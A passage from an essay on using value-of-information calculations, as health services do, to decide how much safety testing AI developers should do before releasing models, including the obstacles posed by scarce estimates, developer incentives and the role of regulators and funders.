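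But those numbers are hard to get. Health economists can draw on decades of research when they argue about the price of a year of healthy life, while a developer would have to put a figure on a catastrophe that has never happened. Test error rates are also mostly unknown. When experts have to supply the estimates, one cyber risk model can take each of them up to a month of part-time work. Companies release new AI models so often that an analysis on the English timetable of 10 to 12 weeks could easily be out of date before it was finished. Developers would probably have to build one simple model for the analysis and update it for each release.

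Incentives may be a bigger obstacle for AI developers than for health services. A published calculation would reveal how much weight a developer gives to harm to other people. If it showed that another month of testing was worthwhile, and the developer released the model anyway, critics and courts could use it against the developer. A calculation that found more testing wasn't worthwhile might look like an excuse for skipping it. A developer could avoid both problems by doing the calculation privately, so the lack of published examples doesn't prove that nobody uses the method.

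Regulators and research funders are more like the English programme. A regulator can require an evaluation, but the developer pays for it and usually decides what to do with the result. A charity might fund a $1.9 million trial of whether AI helps novices with biology without knowing whether any company would change its safeguards afterwards. Before paying for a larger trial, it could ask the companies what result would make them act. If they won't say, the charity has to estimate the chance that they will act on the result and discount the trial's value accordingly.

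A regulator could also require a value of information calculation, as the Dutch do. But a developer that supplied its own payoffs could choose ones that make further tests look worthless, so the regulator would need to set some of the inputs itself, especially the monetary value of harm to the public, much as a health service can set the monetary value of a year of healthy life.
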